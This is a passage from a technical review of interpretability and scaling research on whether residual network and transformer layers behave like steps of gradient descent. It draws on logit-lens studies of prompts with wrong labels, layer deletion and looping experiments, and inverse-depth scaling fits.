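Entropy neurons affect the scores through the normalisation in the readout. If a neuron adds a vector that the output matrix maps to zero, the vector still makes the state longer. The normalisation then shrinks the rest of the state, which moves all the scores closer together.

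For example, suppose the readout divides a state by its length, and the added vector is perpendicular to the state and equally long. The scores shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With two tokens whose scores differed by 3, the leading token's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.89. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.11 when that token is correct, and falls from 3.05 to 2.23 when it is wrong. The average loss therefore falls if the leading token is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

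The cosine between this update and the early-exit gradient is exactly zero. A very short step at right angles to the state hardly changes the state's length, so the update helps only when the step is long. An update can therefore improve the average prediction without meeting the half-space condition.

### The reply from expected loss

All these cases are compatible with the descent view. No block has access to the next token, so a block can at best lower the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the tokens that might come next. Some updates that do this will make the prediction worse for the actual next token.

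Copy suppression fits this reply well. Confident wrong answers and lost guesses of "the" also fit it if gains elsewhere outweigh them. For the image classifiers, the average is over the training images, so the reply is consistent with the result in ResNet-110, where the last block lowered the training loss but raised the test loss.

The reply is harder to assess when later layers make predictions worse on average for a whole class of inputs. Prompts that contain wrong answers are the best-studied example.

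### Prompts with wrong answers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models text-classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, all the example labels were wrong in a consistent way. In a sentiment task, for example, every positive text was labeled "negative" and every negative text "positive". The model then had to label a new text.

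The study used the logit lens to decode a prediction at each layer of eleven models on fourteen datasets. It counted a two-class prediction as correct if the true label's probability was above that label's median for the dataset, which corrects for a model's general preference for one label.

Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples in the prompt were correct. When they were wrong, accuracy was similar through the early layers, then diverged and fell. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

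They also removed the later layers altogether, keeping the first 30 in GPT-2 XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX-20B. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Wrong examples: full → shortened | Correct examples: full → shortened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain of ten points is clearly larger than the noise. But the direction is consistent across other models. On all fourteen datasets, Llama 2 7B did better after 19 of its 32 layers than after the last one.

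Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, which the logit lens decodes poorly. On the dataset they show, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong examples peaked at about 40% to 45% at an early layer of each model and fell to chance by the last layer. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a poor decoder.

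Late attention heads caused most of the drop in accuracy. Removing only the late attention layers from GPT-J raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, whereas removing only the late feed-forward networks raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues found five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and promote those labels. Removing these heads shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly labelled examples and prompts with wrongly labelled ones by an average of 38.9%.

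### Two losses that disagree

The later layers in these experiments could be lowering one loss while raising another. Halawi and colleagues scored predictions against the true label, but the models were trained to continue text. If a text contains 40 consistently mislabelled examples, the next label is probably wrong too.

A late block can raise the loss against the true label while lowering the expected loss for predicting how the text continues. Suppose the true label is "positive", but the next label is "negative" in 90% of texts like the prompt. If the block lowers the decoded probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.2, the loss against the true label rises from 0.36 to 1.61, but the expected loss over continuations falls from 1.12 to 0.36.

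GPT-J's mistakes support this explanation. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the prompt's pattern implied as the number of examples grew, and by 40 examples it did so about twice as often as at the start. A confused model would instead spread its errors evenly over the wrong labels.

Random labels give no reason to expect one label over another, so a model that follows the prompt should become less accurate without favoring any particular wrong answer. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 percentage points and consistently wrong labels lowered it by 28. This is roughly what the explanation predicts.

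The three models that Belrose and colleagues tested fit this explanation less well. Their accuracy would have ended below chance if the late layers had fully adopted the pattern in the prompt. It fell only to chance, so the models moved away from the true answer without fully adopting the one the prompt implied. This could also happen if the models were predicting the next label but gave some weight to the possibility that it would be correct.

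Kaya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the training target is known. They examined a version of VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in training that made it classify any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. On images with the square, accuracy against the true labels was 87% at the fourth added classifier, 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. The network labelled 98% of these images "dog", so the later layers made the predictions much worse by the true labels but almost perfect by the attacker's rule.

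The explanation doesn't apply when the examples in the prompt are correct, because the true label and the implied label are then the same. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the layer where the two kinds of prompt diverge improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct examples. They suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the pretraining objective and the classification task. The averages in the table only weakly support this, since removing late layers changed accuracy with correct examples by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy can also fall while the loss improves, so these results don't show that the loss rose.

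The reply that appeals to expected loss also has to specify which inputs the average covers. If it covers all text, later layers can raise the loss by any amount on one kind of input, as long as they lower it enough on others to bring the average down. The claim then adds nothing to the observation that the average loss falls.

A stronger version of the claim is that each block lowers the expected loss given the text available to it. GPT-2 Small's copy-suppressing head seems to fail this test. In the sentence about John and Mary, the context makes "John" the obvious next word, yet the head still lowers its score. The head applies a rule that helps on average but misses exceptions that the context would reveal. However, it is one of twelve heads in its layer, so the block's whole update could still lower the expected loss.

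An experimenter could test the stronger version by grouping tokens by features of the preceding text, such as whether the leading decoded token has already appeared and how probable it is. If the stronger version is true, the average loss should fall at each block within every group, not just overall. The groups must not depend on the next token, because lowering the leading token's probability always looks harmful if one selects the cases where that token turned out to be correct.

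## Deleting and repeating layers

Most of the evidence so far comes from trained networks running as usual. Researchers have also deleted blocks, swapped them and run them twice. If the blocks are steps of one descent, four things should follow:

- Deleting a block costs little.
- Later blocks make up for part of the damage.
- Neighbouring blocks can trade places.
- An extra step helps, or at least does no harm.

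Suppose the hidden state is a single number $x$, starting at 4, and the loss is $x^2$. Each of ten blocks takes a gradient step that shrinks $x$ by 20%.

| Change to the network | Final state | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Delete the first block | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Delete the first block but keep all later updates as they were | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Add an eleventh block | 0.34 | 0.12 |

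Removing the first block makes every later update 25% longer, because the state is further from the minimum. If the later blocks instead made the same updates as they did with the first block present, the final loss would be five times as high. Swapping blocks changes nothing here, since all ten are the same.

Some of these results would also fit an ensemble, a group of predictors that vote or average their outputs. Dropping one member of a large ensemble does little harm, and the order of the members doesn't matter. But the remaining members don't adjust when one is removed, and there is no reason counting one member twice should help. Compensation by the remaining layers and gains from repeating a layer are therefore better evidence for descent than deletions that do little harm.

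### Many short paths through a ResNet

The ensemble view comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They start by unrolling the residual formula. For two blocks,

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big).$$

Information can travel from $h_0$ to $h_2$ through neither block, through either one alone, or through both, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$. If the updates were linear, $h_2$ would be a sum with one term per path. Real blocks are nonlinear, so $h_2$ doesn't split up this way, and the paths are not separate predictors whose outputs the network adds together.

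Veit and colleagues trained a ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and then deleted one block at a time, with no further training. Accuracy fell noticeably only when they deleted a block that changes the state's shape, and the drop was modest. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues then deleted several random blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With ten blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, compared with 6.1% for the intact network. They call this a slight drop in performance, although the error more than tripled. With twenty blocks deleted, performance dropped severely.

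Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper has one in a million). But Veit and colleagues argue that most paths hardly matter. They sent gradients back along single paths and found that the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Nearly all of the gradient that reaches the first layer in training comes from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of the total. After $d$ deletions, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

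$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain, and 1.5% of those through 17. The network therefore loses most, but not all, of its useful paths, which fits a tripled error better than a slight drop in performance.

To test whether training needs the long paths, they trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, no worse than the ordinary network's. This result is about how much gradient reaches the weights, and doesn't show whether the blocks' updates point down that gradient.

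Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks whose states have the same shape. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. A ResNet therefore tolerates some reordering, but its blocks are not interchangeable, as they would be if they were identical steps or members of an average.

Cheap deletions have a third explanation, which needs neither descent nor an ensemble. Deleting block $i$ hands $h_i$ to the next block instead of $h_{i+1}$. To second order, the final loss changes by

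$$C_{i+1}(h_i) - C_{i+1}(h_{i+1}) \approx -F_i(h_i)\cdot g^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}F_i(h_i)^\top H\,F_i(h_i),$$

where $g^+$ is the final-loss gradient just after the block and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives there. As shown earlier for Pythia, the dot product with $g^+$ averages zero at a stationary point of training if the block ends in a linear map, as these ResNet blocks do. The remaining cost grows with the square of the update's length, so an update half as long costs only a quarter as much to delete. Any block with a short update is then cheap to lose, whatever it computes.

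Swapping neighbouring blocks hurts performance little for a similar reason. Both blocks still add an update, each computed from a slightly different state. Deleting a layer from VGG hurts more because it replaces the whole state.

### Deletions and swaps in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the single deletions on Pythia 6.9B. They replaced each of its 32 layers in turn with the identity, which passes the state on unchanged, and measured the loss on the Pile's validation set. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

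They suggest that a crucial first layer may be a general phenomenon, and cite Veit and colleagues as finding the same in ResNets. But in their text, Veit and colleagues single out the shape-changing blocks, not the first one. The ResNets that Jastrzębski and colleagues designed themselves are a closer match, because they lost most of their accuracy without their first block. A first block with a very long update also fits the second-order formula, in which deleting a long update does more harm.

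Swapping layers is a poor test of whether a network iterates. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 24-layer language model with one that runs the same four layers six times. The looped model is iterative by construction, yet swapping one layer in the middle hurt it far more than it hurt the ordinary model. Each pass through the loop depends on four different layers in a fixed order. A third model, with separate layers at both ends and a loop only in the middle, was about as robust to swaps as the ordinary one.

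### How later layers respond to a missing one

A small rise in the final loss doesn't show whether later layers compensated for the deletion or continued as before. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured directly how later layers responded. The paper studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of the main results come from the 70B Llama on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

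They first ran each prompt normally and recorded the state at every layer. Then they ran it again with one layer skipped, which gave altered states $\bar h_l$ at the layers after it. For every later layer $l$, they computed the relative change in its update,

$$\frac{\lVert F_l(h_l) - F_l(\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert},$$

and took the largest value over all tokens and prompts.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the 70B model strongly changed later updates. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though these layers were about equally important for the model's output. Csordás and colleagues report the largest change they found, so a high value may come from a single token, but a low value is good evidence that the typical change is also small.

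The result is consistent with the finding that deleting layers from Pythia has little effect on loss, because an early layer can matter a great deal to a few tokens in a maths problem and still make little difference to average loss over millions of tokens of text.

In a second version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The model made little use of the other second-half layers' outputs when processing later tokens, although attention could have passed them on.

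Other measurements also show a change at about the same depth. Near the middle of the 70B model, the updates become much shorter relative to the state, and they begin to reinforce what is already in the state instead of partly erasing it. Predictions decoded with the logit lens also start to approach the final output there. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half makes largely independent adjustments to the current token's prediction.

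That independence seems to be evidence against descent, in which each step should depend on the state that the previous step produced. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the steps. Suppose 40 layers, half of the 70B model's 80, together reduce an error from 1 to 0.1, each removing the same 5.6% of what remains. If the first of these layers is deleted, each later update grows by only 6%, but the final error is 0.106, compared with 0.156 if the later updates had stayed the same. The larger updates remove nearly nine-tenths of the error that the deletion would otherwise add, though the change in any one layer would be hard to see.

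A low relative change in each layer is therefore compatible with both a gentle descent through the second half and an ensemble. The direction of the changes would distinguish the two, but Csordás and colleagues report only the size. Under descent, the changes in later updates should add up to a vector that points roughly the same way as the missing update, while there is no reason to expect this in an ensemble.

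The first half of the layers is harder to reconcile with descent. These layers strongly alter what later layers do, including at other tokens, as one would expect if they built features for those layers to use. If the layers of these models do perform descent, it is probably only from about the middle onwards.

Even this division doesn't hold in every model. The early layers of Qwen 3 32B seem to work independently of one another across tokens, and one layer gathers most of their results at once. The smaller Qwen 3 models show the same pattern as Llama, but more weakly.

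*From Words to Amino Acids* extends the skipping experiment to 26 protein language models from seven families. Some of these models fill in masked amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on masked positions where they hadn't skipped it. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation, and in the ESM2 family this pattern became clearer as models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. In ESM3, by contrast, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly in the first half. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, the pattern didn't strengthen with size. Weak dependence among late layers evidently isn't limited to language or next-token prediction.

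### Harder problems

If a model worked through a problem one sub-result at a time, longer problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score rises when later layers matter more. They computed it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each chain length in MQuAKE, whose questions require several facts in succession. It stayed level in both.

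They also replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state, to find the layer after which the model no longer needs that token. In a simple arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed every token until about the middle of the network. It did not need the numbers for later steps of the calculation any longer than the numbers for earlier steps.

These results are evidence against step-by-step composition of sub-results. They are weaker evidence against descent, because a descent with a fixed number of steps runs all of them on every problem and may end further from the minimum on hard ones. The depth score also measures only effects on later tokens, so it would miss any extra computation that late layers do for the current token's prediction.

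The fixed depth may come from training more than from the architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found that they used more layers for later steps of a calculation, although this finding rests on manually inspecting four examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems barely changed how it used its layers.

Following earlier work by Jin and colleagues, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) hypothesise the opposite in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, that harder tasks leave fewer layers "idle". They count a layer as idle when the states before and after it have a cosine similarity above roughly 95%. This criterion is weak because Csordás and colleagues found very high similarity between neighbouring states throughout Llama 3.1 70B, including at layers whose removal strongly affects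 the rest.

### Running layers twice

The remaining prediction is that an extra step will help. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that repeating the last block of ResNet-110 helped only after they shortened its steps. Experiments on pretrained language models have had broadly similar results.

In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looped a range of consecutive layers in a frozen Gemma 2 2B, with a loop count of three. They tried every possible range on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Looping lowered accuracy for every range, in some cases almost to chance.

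They then averaged the states from successive passes. If $h$ is the state before an extra pass and $G(h)$ is the total update from the repeated layers, the average of the states before and after the pass is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + (h + G(h))\big] = h + \tfrac{1}{2}G(h).$$

Averaging therefore halves the step for a single extra pass, much as the scaling factor shortened it in the ResNet. The best ranges were at 40–60% of the model's depth, or layers 10–13 in Gemma 2 2B.

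Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B a second time. They chose the layers by how repeating them changed perplexity on held-out text, measured after rescaling the output scores to correct for overconfidence. Without this correction, many repeats lowered perplexity merely by making the probabilities more even.

| Model | Benchmark | Normal accuracy | With repeated layers |
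|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, averaged | WinoGrande | 68.75% | 69.53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, averaged | GSM8K | 25.02% | 26.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B, averaged | GSM8K | 68.46% | 68.52% |
| Llama 3 8B, averaged | WinoGrande | 76.16% | 76.64% |
| Llama 3 8B, averaged | MMLU | 34.50% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 76.6% |

None of the table's gains from averaging exceeds its margin of error, and Lys and colleagues chose the layers on WinoGrande itself, which biases that row upward. Still, the two Gemma models improved in ten of twelve comparisons and got worse in only one. Random noise of the same size mostly lowered the smaller Gemma model's accuracy, so the direction of the extra update seems to matter. Llama 3 8B improved in two of five comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, the gain on GSM8K just misses conventional significance (p = 0.06), and the gain on MATH-500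 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74).

Kapl and colleagues repeated blocks of four middle layers and found that an ordinary model rarely benefited. Models grown during training by duplicating their middle layers gained much more, with up to twice the accuracy on a word-copying task. Even in these models, the first repeat brought most of the gain, two repeats were usually best, and further repeats often lowered accuracy. Neighbouring groups of layers in these models had started from the same weights, which may be why one group could replace another.

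The location of the best layers to repeat also fits poorly with the descent view. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found these layers at 45–60% of depth across nine architectures, close to the range that Lys and colleagues found. If the late layers descend the loss of the current prediction, repeating those should help most.

Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, report that a pretrained model can be trained to predict well with repeated layers, but that this can make it predict worse without the repetition, because both modes share the same weights. This conflict should be slight if the model's layers already took steps that worked equally well when applied once or twice.

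### The final loss and the decoded prediction

All the deletion experiments measure how a block affects the output after the remaining blocks have run. The cost of deleting block $i$ is

$$C_{i+1}(h_i) - C_i(h_i),$$

whereas the block's improvement of the decoded prediction is

$$E(h_i) - E(h_{i+1}).$$

Deleting the last layer gives the same predictions as applying the logit lens just before it, because no other layers follow. Belrose and colleagues found that nearly every layer of Pythia 6.9B can be deleted with little effect on the model's predictions. If this holds for the last layer, the logit lens applied just before it must predict almost as well as the full model.

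At any earlier block, the block's effect on the decoded prediction's loss and the effect of its deletion on the final loss can differ in size and even in sign. In the earlier four-block example, the second block makes the decoded prediction worse, but deleting it could still raise the final loss from 0.69 to 4 if the third block depends on a feature that the second one adds. The first block improves the decoded prediction, but deleting it could leave the final loss unchanged if the second block would then make the same improvement. The change in final loss after deleting a block therefore doesn't show whether that block improved the decoded prediction.

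## The path through the layers and the gain from added depth

The shape of the path that the updates trace through the space of hidden states offers another test of the descent view. If the updates are small steps down a smooth surface, consecutive updates should point in similar directions. A deeper network should follow the same path more accurately, in more and shorter steps.

Larger descent steps can look different. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 10y^2)$, a bowl with curvature 1 along $x$ and 10 along $y$. The state starts at (1, 0.1), where the gradient is (1, 1) and the loss is 0.55. Each step subtracts the gradient times a fixed step size.

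| Step size | Gradient after one step | Cosine between first two steps | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.95, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 0.19 | (0.81, −0.9) | −0.05 | 0.37 |

At a step size of 0.19, the first step overshoots along $y$ and the next moves back. The two steps are nearly perpendicular, yet both are steepest-descent steps, and the loss falls faster than with the short steps. Weakly correlated updates are therefore consistent with descent, though not with descent in small, smooth steps.

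The cosines between updates and the gradient in Pythia 6.9B never exceeded 0.05 in size, which also suggests that neighbouring updates are weakly correlated. Suppose every update has a cosine of −0.05 with a gradient that never changes direction, and the updates are otherwise unrelated. Two neighbouring updates then have a cosine of 0.05², or 0.0025, with each other, so they are nearly perpendicular even though both point downhill.

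### Angles between layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three accounts of how language models use their layers:

- **Composition:** each layer builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's.
- **A smooth path:** the layers approximate a continuous movement of the state, and more layers approximate it better. Descent by small steps would be one such movement.
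- **Averaging:** many layers estimate the same overall change, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel. This is a version of the ensemble view.

They ran Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, on about two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between each token's states before and after every layer. The first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, each of the 22 layers in between turned it by about the same smaller angle, roughly 0.45 radians (26 degrees). The states of the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, almost stopped turning partway through the layers.

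Liu and colleagues count this against composition, under which they would expect the state to stop changing early for simple inputs and keep changing for complex ones. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Under composition, a deeper model should instead keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new layers after them. Qwen 2.5 and OPT gave similar results, except that OPT's last layer turned the state much less.

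However, an angle measures only how far a state moves. A layer could turn every token by 26 degrees while building a new feature for later layers to use. Liu and colleagues accept a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. To illustrate this, they traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and found that an earlier group of layers retrieves facts about the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle". This is one prompt in one model; the smaller Pythia models they tried couldn't complete it.

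They measured the angle between consecutive updates to distinguish averaging from a smooth path. The angle was typically large, which is evidence against a smooth path, though they note that they had no reference value.

The angles between states support the same conclusion. Twenty-two turns of 0.45 radians add up to 9.9 radians, but the angle between any two directions is at most 3.14. The state therefore travels at least three times as far as necessary, which usually wouldn't happen in a smooth descent towards a single minimum.

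But completely unrelated updates are hard to reconcile with the shrinking angles. Twelve unrelated steps of length 1 typically move a state a distance of $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.5. If a model with four times as many layers takes steps a quarter as long, the distance is $\sqrt{48}/4$, about 1.7. Unless the middle layers of deeper models move the state less in total, their updates must have some direction in common. A shared component too weak to notice between two neighbouring updates can still add up over dozens of layers.

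The code behind these measurements also passes the state at each layer through the model's last block, decodes a prediction, and records the loss. The paper doesn't report these losses, which would have shown how the angles relate to progress on the prediction.

### Loss and the number of layers

Liu and colleagues then asked how much additional layers lower a model's final loss. They used published results for the Chinchilla models, which researchers trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on model size and the amount of training data. For a model with width $m$, $\ell$ layers and $D$ training tokens, they fitted

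$$\text{loss} = L_0 + a\,m^{-p} + b\,\ell^{-q} + c\,D^{-r},$$

where the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The depth exponent $q$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula's predictions were off by only 0.4% on average.

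Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 203 results, after excluding the 40 with the highest losses because they didn't follow the power law. Wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. The original fit gave an exponent of 1.2, but refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the data gave an average of 1.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The two estimates are more than nine standard deviations apart, so the two procedures probably didn't fit the data in the same way. An exponent near 1 is plausible, but the data don't determine it precisely.

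Both averaging and a smooth path predict that the loss falls as a power of the depth $\ell$, but with different exponents. On a smooth path, each layer replaces a short stretch of curve with a straight step, which causes an error proportional to $1/\ell^2$. If the errors are independent, $\ell$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}$ times one error, so the total is proportional to $\ell^{-3/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error in the state, so it should fall as $1/\ell^3$. Under averaging, each layer contributes an error proportional to $1/\ell$, so the total is proportional to $\ell^{-1/2}$ and the loss falls as $1/\ell$.

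To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention, with 6 to 48 layers, to imitate a "teacher" network with 128 blocks. In one version, the teacher repeated a single block, so its states followed a smooth path. In the other, every block had independent random weights, so the states followed something closer to a random walk. Some of the trained networks used a more accurate stepping method, in which each block first estimates the state half a step ahead and computes its update from there.

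| Teacher | Student | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated block | ordinary | 3 | about 3 |
| Repeated block | half-step | 5 | about 4 |
| Independent blocks | ordinary | 1 | about 1 |
| Independent blocks | half-step | 1 | about 1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the likely cause because the exponent in language models is close to 1, but they say they can't exclude other mechanisms.

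Their own experiments suggest an alternative explanation. Students of the repeated-block teacher had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed well below 3 when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, because those students learned slowly. Language models often have sharply peaked outputs too, and their training ends well before the loss stops falling. The angles between updates aren't decisive either, because they were smaller in students of the smooth teacher than in the others but still far from zero.

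### Averaging can look like descent

Averaging would also produce much of the evidence for the descent view. Suppose the ideal final state is a vector $t$ of length 1, the state starts at zero, and the loss is the squared distance to $t$. Each of $L$ layers adds $t/L$ plus an error of length $1/L$. The errors are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. After $l$ layers, the loss is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{l}{L}\Big)^2 + \frac{l}{L^2}.$$

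With ten layers, the loss falls from 1 at the start to 0.30 halfway and 0.10 at the end. With twenty layers, it ends at 0.05. The loss never rises from one layer to the next, and every update points, on average, in a direction that lowers it. Yet no layer's update depends on the error remaining after the earlier layers.

This simple averaging doesn't quite fit the measurements either. Neighbouring updates in the example have a cosine of 0.5. For a cosine of 0.05, the squared length of each layer's error must be 19 times that of its useful part. The loss after 24 layers would then be 19/24, or 0.79, hardly better than doing nothing. For averaging to work with nearly perpendicular updates, most of each layer's error must lie in directions that don't affect the loss.

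*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why layers might average. Three of its four authors also worked on the Chinchilla analysis, so this isn't independent support. The team trained small attention networks on prompts of labeled inputs. Given a new input, the network had to output the average label of the two most similar inputs in the prompt.

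Ordinary attention passes its similarity scores through a softmax, which lets it concentrate on a few tokens. Linear attention uses the raw scores. The loss stopped falling after one or two layers with linear attention, but with softmax attention it kept falling towards a much lower floor, and the part above the floor shrank with an exponent close to 1. This held for every data distribution tested.

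They explain the result by splitting the loss. Let $A_L$ be the average squared error of one layer's answer and $C_L$ the average product of two different layers' errors. The loss of the averaged answer is exactly

$$C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}.$$

If two layers have errors of 3 and 1, then $A_L$ is 5, $C_L$ is 3 and the loss is 4, the square of the average error. Adding layers reduces the effect of their disagreement but can't remove the error they share. Peng and colleagues point out that this identity doesn't imply that loss falls as $1/L$, because $A_L$ and $C_L$ can change with depth. In the experiments, both $C_L$ and the difference $A_L - C_L$ approached constants.

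In the main version of this model, each layer reads the same unchanging prompt and the output is the average of the layers' answers, so the layers are an ensemble even before training. When Peng and colleagues put inputs and labels into one shared state that every layer updates, the loss still fell roughly as $1/L$ at moderate depths and beyond. That version is closer to a real transformer, but it is still a toy model on an artificial task.

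Gradient descent can also give a loss that falls as $1/L$. Peng and colleagues analysed linear attention on an easier task, copying the label of a matching input. If all layers apply the same update, the fraction of the error that remains in a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda$ is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{L}\Big)^L,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the total size of the updates. This is exactly what $L$ equal gradient steps would leave on a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$. Directions with high variance improve within a few layers and the others take much longer, and together they produce a power law. If the input variance in the $k$-th direction falls as $1/k^2$ and the variance of the weights that generate the labels falls as $1/k$, the loss from equal steps falls as $1/L$. The trained networks, whose layers could differ, did better, with an exponent of about 1.5.

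Inverse-depth scaling therefore doesn't rule out descent. But the descent explanation requires data with the right distribution of variances, whereas Peng and colleagues found the same exponent with softmax attention across all the distributions they tested. The scaling results also compare separately trained networks, so they don't show how the loss changes from layer to layer within a single network.

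### Straight paths and aligned blocks

*Residual Alignment* reports more regularity in its ResNets. Their states lie roughly on a line at equal distances, and their blocks respond to their inputs in similar ways, as shown by each block's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the block's update changes when its input changes slightly. The directions that one block's Jacobian stretches most are nearly the same as those of other blocks, and each of these directions nearly matches the output direction it produces. This alignment between blocks was absent in networks without residual connections.

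Gradient descent would produce such an alignment. If a block's update is $-\eta\nabla E$, its Jacobian is $-\eta H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. $H$ is symmetric, so its input and output directions match, and it should be similar at neighbouring states.

The sign is wrong for ordinary gradient descent, however, because its steps should get shorter as the state nears the correct class. In *Residual Alignment*, the largest stretching factor of block $i$ is about $1/i$. After $i$ equal steps the state is about $i$ steps long, so stretching it by $1/i$ gives one more step of the same length. If the blocks act almost linearly, as this match suggests, a state that is 10% further along gets a 10% longer update, because the blocks amplify a direction that is already present.

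The pattern was clear only in roughly the last ten of a ResNet-34's sixteen blocks, and the researchers measured it on training images. They also penalised large weights heavily, which strengthened the effect. Their convolutional networks reached at most 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% for the ordinary ResNet-110 that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained.

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) looked for the same alignment in 38 language models and found it between layers and between tokens. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, it grew during training, most strongly between adjacent layers. Across the models without fine-tuning, the strength of alignment accounted for 75% of the variation in benchmark scores ($R^2 = 0.75$), more than model size or depth did. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't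 show that alignment improves them.

To measure how straight the path is, Aubry and colleagues rescaled every update to length 1 and divided the number of updates by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1. The average was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones.

For comparison, a path of perpendicular steps through $L$ layers scores $\sqrt{L}$, or about 5.7 for 32 layers. A 32-layer model with a score of 4.25 has an average cosine of only 0.025 between pairs of updates. Training makes the path straighter than chance, but most of each update is still in a direction the other updates don't share. This is consistent with the weak correlation Liu and colleagues found between neighbouring updates. The score doesn't measure whether the shared direction lowers the loss.

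### Why later steps become relatively smaller

The states in these language models are less evenly spaced than those in the ResNets. In most of the models, the length of the state grows roughly exponentially with depth. However, *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes growth in proportion to depth for the standard transformer design, in which each block normalises the state before using it.

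As the state grows, an update of the same length turns it less. Suppose every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the state:

| Updates so far | Length of the state | Turn from the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 7° |

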